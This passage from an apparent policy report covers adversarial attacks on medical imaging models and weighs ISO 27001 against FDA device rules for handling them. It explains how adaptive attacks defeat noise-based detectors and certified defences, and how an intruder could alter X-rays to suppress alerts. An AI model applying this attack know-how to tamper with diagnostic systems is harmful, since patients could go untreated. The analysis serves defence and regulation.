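The inner part finds the change δ to image *x*, within the limit ε, that increases the loss most, usually with PGD. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to minimise the average loss on these altered images. If the inner attack takes ten steps, each weight update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

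Adversarial training also makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues tested a network on small everyday photographs. With ordinary training, its accuracy was 95.2% on unaltered images and 3.5% under a PGD attack with a limit of eight grey levels. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3%.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the share of images that someone has attacked. If that share is *a*, adversarial training gives more correct answers overall only when

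*a* × (45.8 − 3.5) > (1 − *a*) × (95.2 − 87.3)

which means that *a* must exceed 15.7%, or about one image in six. No hospital is likely to face anything like that. The sum treats all errors as equally bad, however, and an attacker chooses errors that pay or hurt. An X-ray model with two possible answers and a smaller limit might also lose less accuracy. The result should therefore not decide the matter for a medical device, but it shows why a manufacturer might reasonably refuse this defence for a triage program and want it for a model that approves insurance claims.

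*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes adversarial training as one of the few defences to keep any advantage under adaptive attack, though it performs poorly. Medical uses of adversarial training aren't always tested as rigorously. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski review a defence by Lal and colleagues that included adversarial training for models that detect diabetic eye disease. Lal's team considered only FGSM and an attack that adds speckled noise, and the reviewers thought a person could spot both at a glance.

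### Filtering out patches

Filtering tries to clean the image before the model reads it. Filtered-ViT, which Khanal and colleagues presented in November 2025, does this for adversarial patches. For each pixel *i*, its filter looks at the neighbouring pixels *x*ⱼ and picks the value *v* that minimises

Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ × |*v* − *x*ⱼ|

This is a weighted median, which a few extreme pixels barely change. If eight pixels have a brightness of 100 and the ninth has 255, the median with equal weights is 100, while the mean is about 117. Filtered-ViT gives more weight to neighbours that are close, similar in brightness, or in an area that the model scores as important. It does this in windows of three, five and seven pixels a side, and relies most on the window whose pixels vary least.

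The system then makes many copies of the filtered image, each with only a strip or block left visible. A vision transformer classifies every copy, and the most common classification becomes the result. A small patch appears in only some of the copies, so the classifications of the others can outweigh its effect.

Khanal and colleagues tested Filtered-ViT on everyday photographs. With four patches in the corners, each covering 1% of the image, it scored 46.3% on their measure of accuracy under attack, compared with 31.2% for Smoothed-ViT, an earlier system without the filter. With one patch covering 4%, the scores were 36.7% and 35.3%, so the filter made little difference.

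The filter's window size may explain this. On an image 224 pixels wide, a common size for such models, even a patch covering 1% of the area is about 22 pixels across. A seven-pixel window at the patch's centre contains only patch pixels, so the filter can smooth the attacker's pattern but can't replace it with the picture underneath. Someone who knew about the filter could design a coarser pattern to get through. Khanal and colleagues report no such adaptive attack.

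Their figures for unaltered images are also puzzling. Accuracy was 85.1% in the test with one small patch and 67.5% in the test with one large patch, even though unaltered images contain no patch. Perhaps they changed the system's settings between tests. If so, protecting against larger patches makes the system much less accurate on unaltered images.

The medical part of the study used two images with natural flaws that can confuse a model, not adversarial patches. One was a chest X-ray on which an ordinary transformer mistook a pacemaker for a lung mass in 74% of trials, compared with 36% for Filtered-ViT. The other was a brain scan with an artefact that looked like small bleeds, and Filtered-ViT reduced the error rate from 85% to 58%. The filter might therefore be useful outside security, but two images are too few to show this.

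### Guarantees and their limits

Voting can sometimes guarantee that no attack within a stated limit will change the answer, which researchers call certified robustness. Suppose each copy of a 224-pixel-wide image shows only a vertical strip 19 pixels wide, with one copy for each starting position. A patch 22 pixels wide then appears in 22 + 19 − 1 = 40 of the 224 copies. At worst, it moves 40 votes from the right answer to a wrong one, cutting its lead by 80. If the right answer leads by more than 80 votes, no patch of that size can change the result.

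The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of patches grows. Four scattered patches could affect 160 copies, so the right answer would need a lead of more than 320 votes, but there are only 224. Patches in the corners are easier to defend against, because the upper and lower ones can fall in the same strips. Filtered-ViT also filters the image before making the copies. If a patch can change the importance the model assigns to other parts of the image, it may affect strips that don't contain it.

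For changes too small to see, the usual method is randomised smoothing. The system adds heavy random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most common answer. With two possible answers, the guarantee covers any change whose overall size (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) is below

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p* is the share of noisy copies that give the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 0.58. If an attacker changes every pixel of a 512 × 512 image by the same amount, the overall size of the change is 512 times that amount, so the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.58/512, or roughly 0.3 of a grey level, per pixel. Even this guarantee requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 64 grey levels, which could easily hide the thin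 edge of a collapsed lung.

An attacker can also make a change larger than the certified limit that is still hard to see. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes one such method, the Shadow Attack by Ghiasi and colleagues, in which the altered image receives its own certificate for the wrong answer. A certificate shows only that small changes to the submitted image wouldn't alter the answer, so it can't rule out earlier tampering.

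### A detector that adds noise

Other defences leave the model unchanged and try to detect incoming adversarial images. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska add a little random noise to each image and compare the model's scores before and after. They expect the noise to barely change the score for a genuine image but to move the score for an adversarial image back towards the right answer. Their detector repeats this eight times, takes the median, and raises a warning if the score has moved by more than twice the standard deviation of the shifts seen in genuine images.

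They tested the detector on chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, using three pre-trained networks and four attacks: FGSM, PGD, a close variant of PGD, and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of genuine ones. Its lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs.

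These averages leave out failed attacks and images that the model had misread from the start. When the researchers included all 624 chest X-rays for one network, detection was 86.1%. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable because they do no harm, but the false-alarm rate matters more to a hospital. With a rate of 3.0%, a hospital taking 1,000 chest X-rays a week would get about 30 false warnings of tampering, in addition to the example device's 67 alerts.

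A more serious problem is that their attacks stopped as soon as the model's answer changed. This leaves an image just past the threshold, where a small disturbance can tip it back. A real attacker could keep going. Suppose noise raises *z* by 1. If the attack stopped at *z* = −0.2, the score jumps from 0.45 to 0.69. If it continued to *z* = −6, the score rises only from 0.002 to 0.007, and the detector may not flag the image.

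Noise would not neutralise the attacker's pattern in the linear model used earlier to explain adversarial images, although this is how the researchers explain their results. The attack lowered *z* by 2.06, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the strength they found best overall, would typically move *z* by only 0.015 in either direction. Deep networks are not linear, and noise did reverse many of the attacks in the experiment. But this must depend on how the network behaves around those particular images, which an attacker can take into account.

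The paper nevertheless lists "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths, without reporting any attempt to craft one. The researchers argue that an adaptive attack would have to survive noise, which they consider difficult.

Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated two similar detectors. One of them also compared a model's output before and after adding noise, and its inventors had reported catching 71.4% of attacks on small everyday photographs. Tramèr's team made the model's internal scores match those of an ordinary image from another category, rather than aiming for any wrong answer, and detection fell to 17%. When they also averaged the gradient over the noise, detection fell to 0% and the classifier was wrong every time. The other detector combined a noise test with a check on how many steps it took to change the answer. The team searched for images far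 enough from the threshold to survive noise but close enough to pass the second check, and detection again fell to 0%.

The same approach would suit the new detector. An attacker would choose the change δ that minimises

E[ *L*(θ, *x* + δ + η, *y*_false) ]

where η is random noise of the kind the detector adds, E is the average over many draws of it, and *y*_false is the answer the attacker wants. An image that gives the wrong answer with and without noise shows the detector the stability it expects from a genuine image.

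The paper therefore doesn't support the claim that nobody could craft an adaptive attack, and the evidence from similar detectors is against it. Medical images might still be harder to attack than small photographs. Surviving the noise could require a larger change to the image, and Bortsova's team could already see changes of 2.5 grey levels on chest X-rays. An outsider without the model would also have to develop the attack on a substitute, and its resistance to noise would have to carry over to the real model. The detector might well catch such an attacker, especially one unaware of it, but a manufacturer couldn't rely on it against someone who had obtained a copy of the product.

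## The view that ISO 27001 can cover machine-learning threats

No known defence fully protects an imaging model against an attacker who understands how it works. Manufacturers and hospitals therefore have to decide which attacks to guard against, how much to spend on each and who will check the safeguards. Supporters of ISO 27001 think the standard already gives organisations a good method for making these decisions, and that they can treat an attack on a model like any other security risk. The standard (ISO/IEC 27001:2022) sets requirements for an information security management system, which is the set of policies, risk assessments, controls and audits that an organisation uses to protect its information.

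### From scope to certificate

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO/IEC (2022), the two international bodies that publish the standard, describe them as generic and suitable for any organisation. An organisation that claims to conform can't leave any of them out. Annex A lists controls from which the organisation chooses.

The organisation first decides on the scope, meaning the parts of its work that the system will cover. The manufacturer of the example device might include the whole company, or only the team that trains the model, with its data and servers. It then assesses the risks by looking for ways in which information within the scope could lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The standard doesn't prescribe a scoring method. Many organisations score likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, multiply the two, and act on any risk above a limit they have set themselves.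 With a limit of 6, the manufacturer's list might include these risks (all the scores are invented):

| Risk | Likelihood | Consequences | Score | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen password to copy training X-rays | 3 | 4 | 12 | Require a second login step |
| A supplier delivers poisoned training images | 2 | 5 | 10 | Record each image's source and check samples |
| An intruder alters an X-ray in a hospital's PACS to stop an alert | 1 | 4 | 4 | Accept the risk |

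Accepting a risk is a legitimate treatment. An organisation can also avoid a risk by giving up the activity that causes it, or share it with an insurer or a supplier.

The manufacturer next compares its chosen controls with Annex A, in case it has overlooked any, and writes a statement of applicability. *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), quotes what the statement must contain: the necessary controls, the reason for including each one, whether it is in place, and the reason for leaving out any control in Annex A.

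The annex has 93 controls in four groups. The 37 organisational controls include policies, supplier agreements and incident handling. Eight concern people, such as background checks and training, and 14 are physical, such as locks and secure cabling. The other 34 are technological, such as logins, backups and software testing. The previous edition, from 2013, had 114 controls. The 2022 edition merged many of them and added 11, including one on threat intelligence (collecting information about attackers and their methods).

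Once the controls are running, the organisation must measure how well they work and audit itself, using impartial auditors. Senior managers review the results, and staff correct any problems found. An organisation that wants a certificate also hires an outside certification body, which normally carries out a full audit every three years and shorter ones in between.

TÜV SÜD's *Certificate* (2025) is an example of what a customer receives after certification. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, issued it to DIN, Germany's national standards institute. It attests that DIN "has established and applies" an information security management system according to its statement of applicability. The scope is digital platforms for managing standards, but the certificate gives no test results for any of them. It is valid from August 2025 to August 2028.

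Medical technology companies hold ISO 27001 certificates too. *Quality that is measurable*, a page from the medical technology group BAYOONET, lists ISO 27001 beside ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices. The large cloud companies are certified for their data centres and services. A manufacturer that rents their servers can rely on the certificate for the building and hardware, but not for the model it runs there. Some hospitals are also certified, although the certificate may cover only the IT department. A buyer has to read any certificate's scope, because a manufacturer could have a valid certificate that covers its office systems but not the team that trains its models.

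### Why supporters think the standard is broad enough

The standard names no technology, so it does not exclude machine learning. If a manufacturer identifies poisoning as a threat to the integrity of its training data, it must assess and treat that risk, even though no control in Annex A has "poisoning" in its title. The manufacturer is not limited to the controls in the annex, because the clauses that ANSI quotes allow organisations to design their own controls or take them from any source. The 2013 edition called Annex A "comprehensive", whereas the 2022 edition calls it a non-exhaustive list of "possible" controls.

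Hinson (2025), in *ISO 27001 SoA with custom controls*, discusses how an organisation can add its own controls to the statement of applicability. The manufacturer of the example device could add a control requiring staff to attack each new version of the model with PGD, and with images built on a substitute model, before releasing it. An auditor could then ask for the test records, as they would for backup records.

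Supporters can also point out that most attacks on a model go through systems and suppliers the standard already covers. To poison the training data, an attacker has to reach the data or one of its suppliers. To steal the model's weights, an attacker needs an account on the right server. To suppress the alert for the man with chest pain, an outsider has to change either his X-ray in the PACS or the threshold in the program's settings. The internet surveys described earlier found thousands of DICOM servers that accepted connections without a login. Any competent risk assessment would find that problem, and fixing it doesn't require a new standard.

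Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) make the fullest argument for this view in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, published by the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA). They reason that AI is essentially software, so security measures for software also apply to AI if someone explains how. They sort attacks on AI under the three properties that ISO 27001 protects. Model theft breaches confidentiality, evasion and poisoning breach integrity, and a "sponge example", an input designed to make the model compute for so long that it stops serving other users, can harm availability. In a footnote, they add that attacks not specific to AI could do even more damage to all three properties.

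Their main example is poisoning. Existing software quality standards already include measures against data manipulation, but readers would not learn from them that these measures also help against poisoning. Bezombes and colleagues therefore recommend guidance that makes the connection, either in separate documents or in new editions of existing standards. They recommend using ISO 27001 with ISO/IEC 27002, which explains its controls, and ISO 9001, the general quality management standard.

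It is less clear how much protection they expect from this. In their analysis they write that general standards can help to mitigate "many" of the risks to AI, but in their conclusions they write only that the standards can "partially mitigate" them. They also describe several limits. Some models are too opaque for the usual software quality checks. Standards do not fully cover tracing data and model components back to their origins, which matters to a manufacturer that builds on a public pre-trained network. Research on adversarial examples was also still moving too fast for anyone to standardise the defences completely. This limit still seems to apply, given how easily Tramèr and colleagues weakened thirteen published defences.

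A more recent statement of the view is *AI security standard at FDIS*, a February 2026 post of a few paragraphs on ISO27001security, a site run by Hinson's company. It advises organisations to think through the information risks of their use of AI and deal with the most significant first. It adds that technical controls are only part of this, and that deciding whether to use AI matters at least as much. The post doesn't discuss medical devices.

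Advisera's *How to handle artificial intelligence threats using ISO 27001* lists model extraction, model inversion and poisoning among the threats. It recommends eleven controls from Annex A, including an inventory of AI systems, access control, supplier security and change management. Advisera sells software for complying with the standard, so it has a commercial interest in recommending it. The article defines an "adversarial attack" as the submission of deceptive training data, which is a form of poisoning, and does not list evasion as a threat.

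This omission shows a weakness in the argument, because an organisation has to treat every risk it identifies but can fail to identify one. If a specialist in the standard can leave out adversarial images when writing about AI threats, a manufacturer's security manager can miss them too. The standard's flexibility is therefore most useful to organisations that already know what to look for, and the proposed additions are largely meant to help the others.

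### Standards that would fill in the detail

ISO/IEC 27002:2022 gives guidance on carrying out each of the 93 controls in Annex A. BSI, the British standards body, which sells the document, recommends it to manufacturers of AI medical devices. BSI illustrates the danger with the CT-GAN study of faked lung scans and proposes keeping intruders out with barriers such as logins and passwords. Such barriers are suitable against the break-in described in the study, although encrypting the scanner's traffic would also have helped. Logins would not stop the dishonest dermatologist, who is an authorised user.

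ISO 27799 adapts the controls in ISO/IEC 27002 to health care. ISO (2025) published the third edition in December 2025, explaining that these controls are "intentionally generic" and that health care has its own needs, such as balancing security against clinical safety. The European version is EN ISO 27799:2026. The standard is meant for hospitals, suppliers of devices and software, and regulators, and it covers medical devices that contain health software. It adds eight controls for health organisations, including ones on identifying patients correctly, validating data on screens and printouts, and reporting incidents to outside bodies. None of their titles mentions machine learning. A certificate for this standard also offers less assurance than one for ISO 27001. Brand Compliance's *ISO 27799 certification for healthcare organizations* states that the company issues its certificates without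 accreditation, so no accreditation body has checked how it awards them.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI and is the closest in form to ISO 27001. It was a draft when Bezombes and colleagues wrote, but ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, and organisations can now be certified to it. Its own annex of controls covers matters such as the quality and origin of data and the effects of an AI system on people. This helps with tracing data and components. Bezombes and colleagues thought the draft handled tracing well on paper, but that few organisations were dealing with it in practice. A manufacturer could run both management systems together, since ISO gives its newer management standards a common structure. PECB, a training and certification company, describes this as an advantage of ISO 27001.

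The newest addition, ISO/IEC 27090, deals most directly with attacks on models. ISO/IEC (2026) published this standard on security threats to AI systems on 14 October 2026, for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* reports that it covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model theft and prompt injection. For each one, it gives about a page on how the attack works, its possible consequences, and how to detect and reduce it. One annex shows which attacks threaten which assets, and at what stage of a system's life. A security manager who used this list would be much less likely to overlook adversarial images.

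A page per attack is not enough to settle how to test a chest X-ray model, however, and the document gives guidance without setting requirements for certification. ISO27001security also criticises it for largely ignoring accidents and attacks by an organisation's own staff. Insider attacks matter here because hospital employees often have legitimate access to the PACS. Another criticism is that the document concentrates on harm to the AI system's owner and gives less attention to harm to other people, so a hospital or manufacturer would need other guidance to cover patient safety. The document also took four years to produce. A second ISO27001security post, *AI security standard 27090*, treats this as an example of the risks of ISO's slow procedures, because so much changed in AI after the project began in 2022.

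### What regulators already accept

Germany has gone furthest in relying on ISO 27001 for medical software. Its public health insurers pay for certain doctor-prescribed health apps that have passed an assessment by BfArM, the federal regulator of drugs and devices. Since April 2022, the makers of these apps have had to show certificates for both ISO 27001 and ISO 13485, according to *Information Security for Digital Health Applications* by the certification company GUTcert. The two standards fit together fairly easily. A consultant named Wegener, interviewed by GUTcert, recommended the ISO 27000 family to app makers as leaner than the alternatives, and compared the structure of ISO 27001 to that of ISO 13485, which device makers already know. The rule doesn't apply to the example device on its hospital server, because it covers apps that patients use themselves, alone or with a clinician.

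European guidance for devices in general gives the standard a much smaller role. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the EU's national regulators, lists ISO 27001 "for information purposes only" in *MDCG 2019-16 rev. 1* (2020). Following a listed standard gives a manufacturer no legal presumption that its device meets the EU's requirements, unless the EU has formally harmonised that standard with the device regulations. The guidance also suggests that hospitals do a risk assessment before they introduce a new device, and gives ISO 27799 as one possible basis.

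International regulators have used the ISO 27000 family more narrowly. The device cybersecurity guide from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2020) takes its list of incident response roles from ISO/IEC 27035, a standard in that family.

*Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* (Jung and Son, 2026) compares Korean, American and European device rules, and its findings suggest why regulators might want more from these standards. Manufacturers' duties to report problems mostly begin when a patient has been harmed or could be. Weaknesses and near misses that fall short of this often go through separate information-security processes. If someone copied the example device's weights, the theft itself would hurt no patient, but the thief could use them to build adversarial images. An information security management system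 would treat the theft as an incident immediately. Jung and Son, however, would rather build cybersecurity into the quality system that device makers already have under ISO 13485, and they don't conclude that ISO 27001 should take over.

### A certified company and an untested model

An ISO 27001 certificate covers only the organisation behind the device, but a hospital's patients depend on the device itself. The manufacturer of the example device could follow every clause and still sell a model that PGD fools every time. Bezombes and colleagues acknowledge that ISO 27001 compliance applies to the organisation, whereas choosing the right security measures requires analysing the particular system.

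Supporters can reasonably reply that a product test describes one version on one day, while manufacturers retrain models, hospitals change their networks and attackers find new methods. A management system requires the manufacturer to keep checking for new risks. It can also include product tests, either under the Annex A control on security testing or under a control the manufacturer writes itself. Device regulation already relies partly on this approach, since ISO 13485 certification also covers a company's processes rather than its products.

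The German rules for health apps require both kinds of evidence. According to Service Bremen, an official information site, the documents a maker must submit include an ISO 27001 certificate, proof of a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into the system, and proof that the maker has fixed the weaknesses they found. A similar rule for imaging devices would answer much of the objection, but it would also have to require test attacks on the model, because penetration testers usually look for conventional weaknesses.

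But even under this reply, the evidence about the product must come from a test, and ISO 27001 doesn't specify one or set a pass mark. Under the standard, an organisation should choose measurements that give comparable and reproducible results. The manufacturer could do this by running the same PGD test on every version of its model. The results would show whether each new version is weaker than the last, but not how it compares with a competitor's product or how it would fare against an attack designed for it. Bezombes and colleagues found the same problem in research on adversarial examples, where results from different teams are often not comparable.

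The organisation also decides how much risk to accept. In the invented table above, the manufacturer gave altered X-rays a score of 4 and did nothing about them. An auditor could question the reasoning, but if the manufacturer had followed its own method consistently, it would probably keep its certificate. A competitor might score the same risk at 12, test its model against several attacks and delay a release that failed. Both companies would hold the same certificate, so to tell them apart a hospital would have to ask each one for its statement of applicability, risk assessment and test results.

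## The view that medical device safety rules should cover them

Supporters of device regulation would examine the product instead of certifying the company that makes it, because a patient with chest pain needs the program to flag his collapsed lung even if someone has tampered with the X-ray. They see an attack on the model as one more way for a device to fail a patient. They therefore think the file that a regulator reviews before the device goes on sale should include evidence that the manufacturer has dealt with such attacks.

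Unlike an ISO 27001 auditor, a regulator can also disagree with the manufacturer about how much risk is acceptable, ask for more tests and keep the product off the market.

This work fits into a quality system that device makers already have. Since 2 February 2026, American quality rules for devices have incorporated ISO 13485, so a manufacturer must document how it designs and checks products, controls suppliers and corrects faults. The FDA treats cybersecurity as part of these duties.

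### What US law requires

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it has applied to new submissions since 29 March 2023. The section covers cyber devices, a term the FDA interprets broadly. The FDA considers a device with a USB port able to connect to the internet, even if its maker never intended it to go online. The example device receives its images over a network, so it qualifies.

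The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device is on the market. The plan must include coordinated disclosure, which means receiving reports of flaws from outside researchers and telling users about them.

The manufacturer must also have processes for designing and maintaining the device that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems, such as the manufacturer's update server, are secure. It must issue updates on a regular schedule for known flaws that are unacceptable, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. The FDA defines an uncontrolled risk as one that leaves an unacceptable chance of harm to patients.

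The last duty is to provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones. If someone discovers a flaw in a library that opens DICOM files, the manufacturer can search its lists for products that contain it.

These duties suit ordinary software flaws better than adversarial images. A flaw in a library can usually be patched, but no known update makes an imaging model fully resistant to attack. This weakness probably still counts as a vulnerability under the FDA's broad definition. But every manufacturer knows about it before sale, so the decision is whether the safeguards around the model leave an acceptable level of risk.

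The bill of materials has a similar gap. The example device's list would include the software library that runs its neural network. The FDA doesn't specify whether it should also include the pre-trained network the manufacturer started from or the source of the training images, even though an attacker could poison either.

Section 524B also applies only when a manufacturer makes a submission to the FDA. It doesn't cover a device the FDA authorised in 2021 if the manufacturer hasn't needed to submit anything since.

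### What the FDA expects in the file

The FDA's guidance of 3 February 2026 explains how to meet these duties. It isn't binding, but Jung and Son argue that in practice manufacturers have to follow such guidance to get a device authorised.

In the guidance, the FDA sets five security objectives: authenticity (which includes integrity), authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and the ability to update the device securely and promptly. On the example device, authenticity means the program can confirm that an X-ray came from the hospital's PACS and that nobody changed it on the way. Authorisation means a user who can see alerts can't also raise the threshold from 0.60 to 0.99. The FDA mentions AI only once in the guidance, where it says the objectives apply to devices containing AI.

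The manufacturer then builds a threat model, a structured account of who might attack the device, how, and with what effect. The FDA recommends treating hospital networks as hostile and assuming that an attacker can alter, block and resend messages on them. In the invented ISO 27001 risk table, the manufacturer gave an adversarially altered X-ray a likelihood of 1 out of 5 and accepted the risk. The manufacturer would struggle to justify that score to an FDA reviewer who expected it to assume an intruder on the network. The threat model should also cover the supply chain, including the risk of poisoning.

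The file should describe the device's security architecture in at least four "views", each made up of diagrams and text. The global system view shows everything the device connects to. The updatability view shows how an update gets from the manufacturer's server to the device, and security use case views show how data moves through particular functions, such as receiving an X-ray and sending an alert.

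The multi-patient harm view covers attacks that could hurt many people at once, such as a poisoned model that reaches every hospital in a routine update. *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues, 2026) cites a ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, that affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities. The attack wasn't on a model, but it shows how many facilities one attack can affect.

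Finally, the FDA expects test results. The manufacturer should show that it has met each security requirement and that its controls work against the threats in its threat model. It should also look for unknown flaws, for instance by fuzz testing, which feeds the software damaged or unexpected input. Penetration testers then try to break in, and their report should give their methods, their findings and how independent they are of the developers. The FDA recommends repeating security tests at regular intervals after release, for example once a year.

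A manufacturer could do all the conventional tests and still not learn how its device handles adversarial images. An adversarial X-ray is a valid DICOM file with ordinary pixel values, so it doesn't crash the software or fail a range check. The manufacturer would have to test its controls against attacks such as PGD. The FDA's list is open-ended enough to include such tests, but it doesn't mention these attacks or set a pass mark for them.

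### Where ISO 27001 fits in the FDA guidance

ISO 27001 doesn't appear in the guidance. The FDA suggests three other frameworks for secure product development: JSP2, a joint security plan for medical devices and health IT; IEC 81001-5-1, which covers security throughout the life of health software; and ANSI/ISA 62443-4-1, which comes from industrial control systems. The closest references to ISO 27001 are in footnotes to the glossary, which cite two related standards, ISO/IEC 27000 and ISO/IEC 27032, as sources for definitions.

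ISO 27001 is not among the three frameworks the FDA names, but the agency accepts others that satisfy its quality rules and tells manufacturers not to abandon processes that already work. A company could use its ISO 27001 system to protect the servers on which it trains models. But the three named frameworks deal with how a company develops a product, and a reviewer could learn little about that from an ISO 27001 certificate alone.

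### From a threat to a test

The safety half of the file follows ISO 14971, which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Manufacturers often split the probability into two parts:

P(harm) = *P*₁ × *P*₂

*P*₁ is the chance that a dangerous situation arises, and *P*₂ is the chance that it then injures someone. Service records give a reasonable estimate of *P*₁ for a cable that wears out, but there are no recorded cases for an adversarial image. A manufacturer that relied on past cases would therefore set *P*₁ at zero and calculate the risk as zero.

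The FDA therefore tells manufacturers to assess exploitability, meaning how easily someone could take advantage of a weakness and by what technical means, rather than estimate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents or statistical models. It makes a similar point about software faults that a manufacturer decides not to fix. A fault that seldom appears in normal use may be acceptable, but an attacker who learns how to trigger it can make it happen continuously. The same reasoning applies to a model's mistakes. The risk that an attacker could make the example device miss a chosen patient's collapsed lung is different from the risk of its ordinary misses.

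Two documents from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, connect this security assessment to the safety assessment. AAMI TIR57 describes a security process that runs alongside the safety process and exchanges information with it. ANSI/AAMI SW96 sets specific requirements for managing security risks, using the framework of ISO 14971. If a threat could injure a patient, the security team reports it to the safety team.

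An entry for the man's X-ray might look like this:

| Step | Entry in the file |
|---|---|
| Threat | An intruder on the hospital network alters the X-ray between the PACS and the program |
| Vulnerabilities | The connection has no protection against changes, and a change of two grey levels can mislead the model |
| Effect on the device | The score falls from 0.83 to 0.39, so no alert goes out |
| Dangerous situation | The X-ray waits in the ordinary queue |
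| Possible harm | The collapsed lung worsens before treatment, and the man could die |
| Control | The PACS and the program use TLS, prove their identity to each other and refuse unprotected connections |
| Test | A tester between the two changes one pixel by one grey level, and the program must reject the image |

Suppose a delay of this kind seriously harms one patient in 50 (an invented figure). With *P*₁ at zero, the calculated risk is zero. If the manufacturer assumes that a capable intruder will succeed, *P*₁ is 1 and each patient attacked has a 2% chance of serious harm. That is the risk the manufacturer would be accepting if it left the connection unprotected. It is not an estimate of how often patients will be harmed, because nobody knows how often such attacks will happen.

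The control itself then needs a safety check. TLS relies on digital certificates that expire. If the program silently refused every image after a certificate expired, all alerts would stop, even for patients nobody had attacked. The FDA advises manufacturers to decide in advance how a device should respond when authentication fails. The example program could mark the X-ray "not analysed" on the worklist and warn the IT department. The tester should also let a certificate expire and check that the warning appears.

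TLS doesn't protect the X-ray while it is stored in the PACS. Requiring the X-ray machine to sign its images would close that gap, but many hospitals have machines that can't do this. The manufacturer could transfer part of the remaining risk to the hospital by telling it how to secure the PACS. The FDA accepts this only if users receive the relevant information and the manufacturer has considered whether they can take on the task.

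Cryptographic checks such as signatures confirm the integrity of data but not its validity, as the FDA acknowledges. The manufacturer should therefore also attack the model directly and record the smallest change that suppresses an alert. If a change of one grey level is enough, the reviewer should know that the whole defence depends on keeping intruders away from the images.

### Guidance written for machine learning

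Under the general guidance, manufacturers have to identify the threat of adversarial images themselves. In January 2025 the FDA published a separate draft on AI-enabled devices, covering their marketing submissions and their management throughout their life. According to Jung and Son, the threats in the draft include data poisoning, model evasion, model inversion, model stealing and data leakage, and the draft also covers overfitting (learning the training examples too closely), bias and performance drift. The last three often arise without an attacker, so a manufacturer has to work out which of its tests concern security and which concern ordinary quality.

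The draft, which contains the most specific American advice on attacks against models, is still not final more than 20 months after it first appeared. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that on 1 October 2026 the FDA made finishing it one of its top priorities for the coming 12 months. The agency is taking comments on its priorities until 30 November.

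FDA reviewers seem to be asking about the subject anyway. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, an article by lawyers at Hogan Lovells, describes a "dramatic increase" in questions about the cybersecurity of AI devices. The lawyers give no figures, and their firm sells device companies help with such questions. Most of their examples concern how companies manage and control data, whether someone could poison it, and who can see personal information. They don't mention a reviewer asking for an adversarial-image test.

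According to Hogan Lovells, the FDA's protective measures include adversarial training, hashes of the training data, access controls, checks on inputs and continuous monitoring of model performance. A hash would reveal whether someone had changed the training images after the manufacturer approved them, but not whether they were already poisoned. Under a safety standard, the manufacturer also has to weigh the attacks that adversarial training prevents against the extra mistakes it causes on ordinary images. This is an advantage of putting the decision in the device file, since a security team working alone might consider only the attacks.

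AAMI has produced a more detailed list of threats. ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025* describes the document as a consensus report covering only threats that are unique to machine learning or affect it differently. It supplements SW96 and covers the stages from data collection to maintenance. According to Hogan Lovells, the FDA has recognised the report, which distinguishes 15 types of threat. They include poisoning, evasion, model inversion, compromised machine-learning libraries and attacks on a model's output. On the example device, an attack on the output could delete the alert after the model had correctly computed a score of 0.83, so improving the model would not prevent it.

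The list helps a manufacturer identify threats and choose controls, but the manufacturer still has to decide what counts as an adequate result for its product.

The equivalent guidance for the safety assessment is ISO/TS 24971-2, on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning. The vote on the final draft, ISO's *Medical devices* (2025), closed on 20 November 2025, but in June 2026 a standards catalogue still listed the document as awaiting publication. The draft covers information security, data management, bias, training and testing, and its annexes give examples of hazards. It doesn't change what ISO 14971 requires, so a manufacturer would use the same method with better guidance on which hazards to consider.

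In the draft, ISO also explains why security and safety teams can misunderstand each other. General standards on AI risk define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, but for a device maker following ISO 14971, risk always concerns harm. The theft of a valuable model is clearly a risk under the general definition but may not be one under ISO 14971.

Chase and colleagues wrote their paper at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, under a US government contract. They reviewed the literature and interviewed manufacturers, hospitals, consultants and security companies. They think manufacturers can manage the new risks by extending existing practices such as threat models and bills of materials, which supports the case for device rules. They would make AI security part of a company's overall software security programme, with secure training data, robustness tests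 and attempts by experts to make the system fail.

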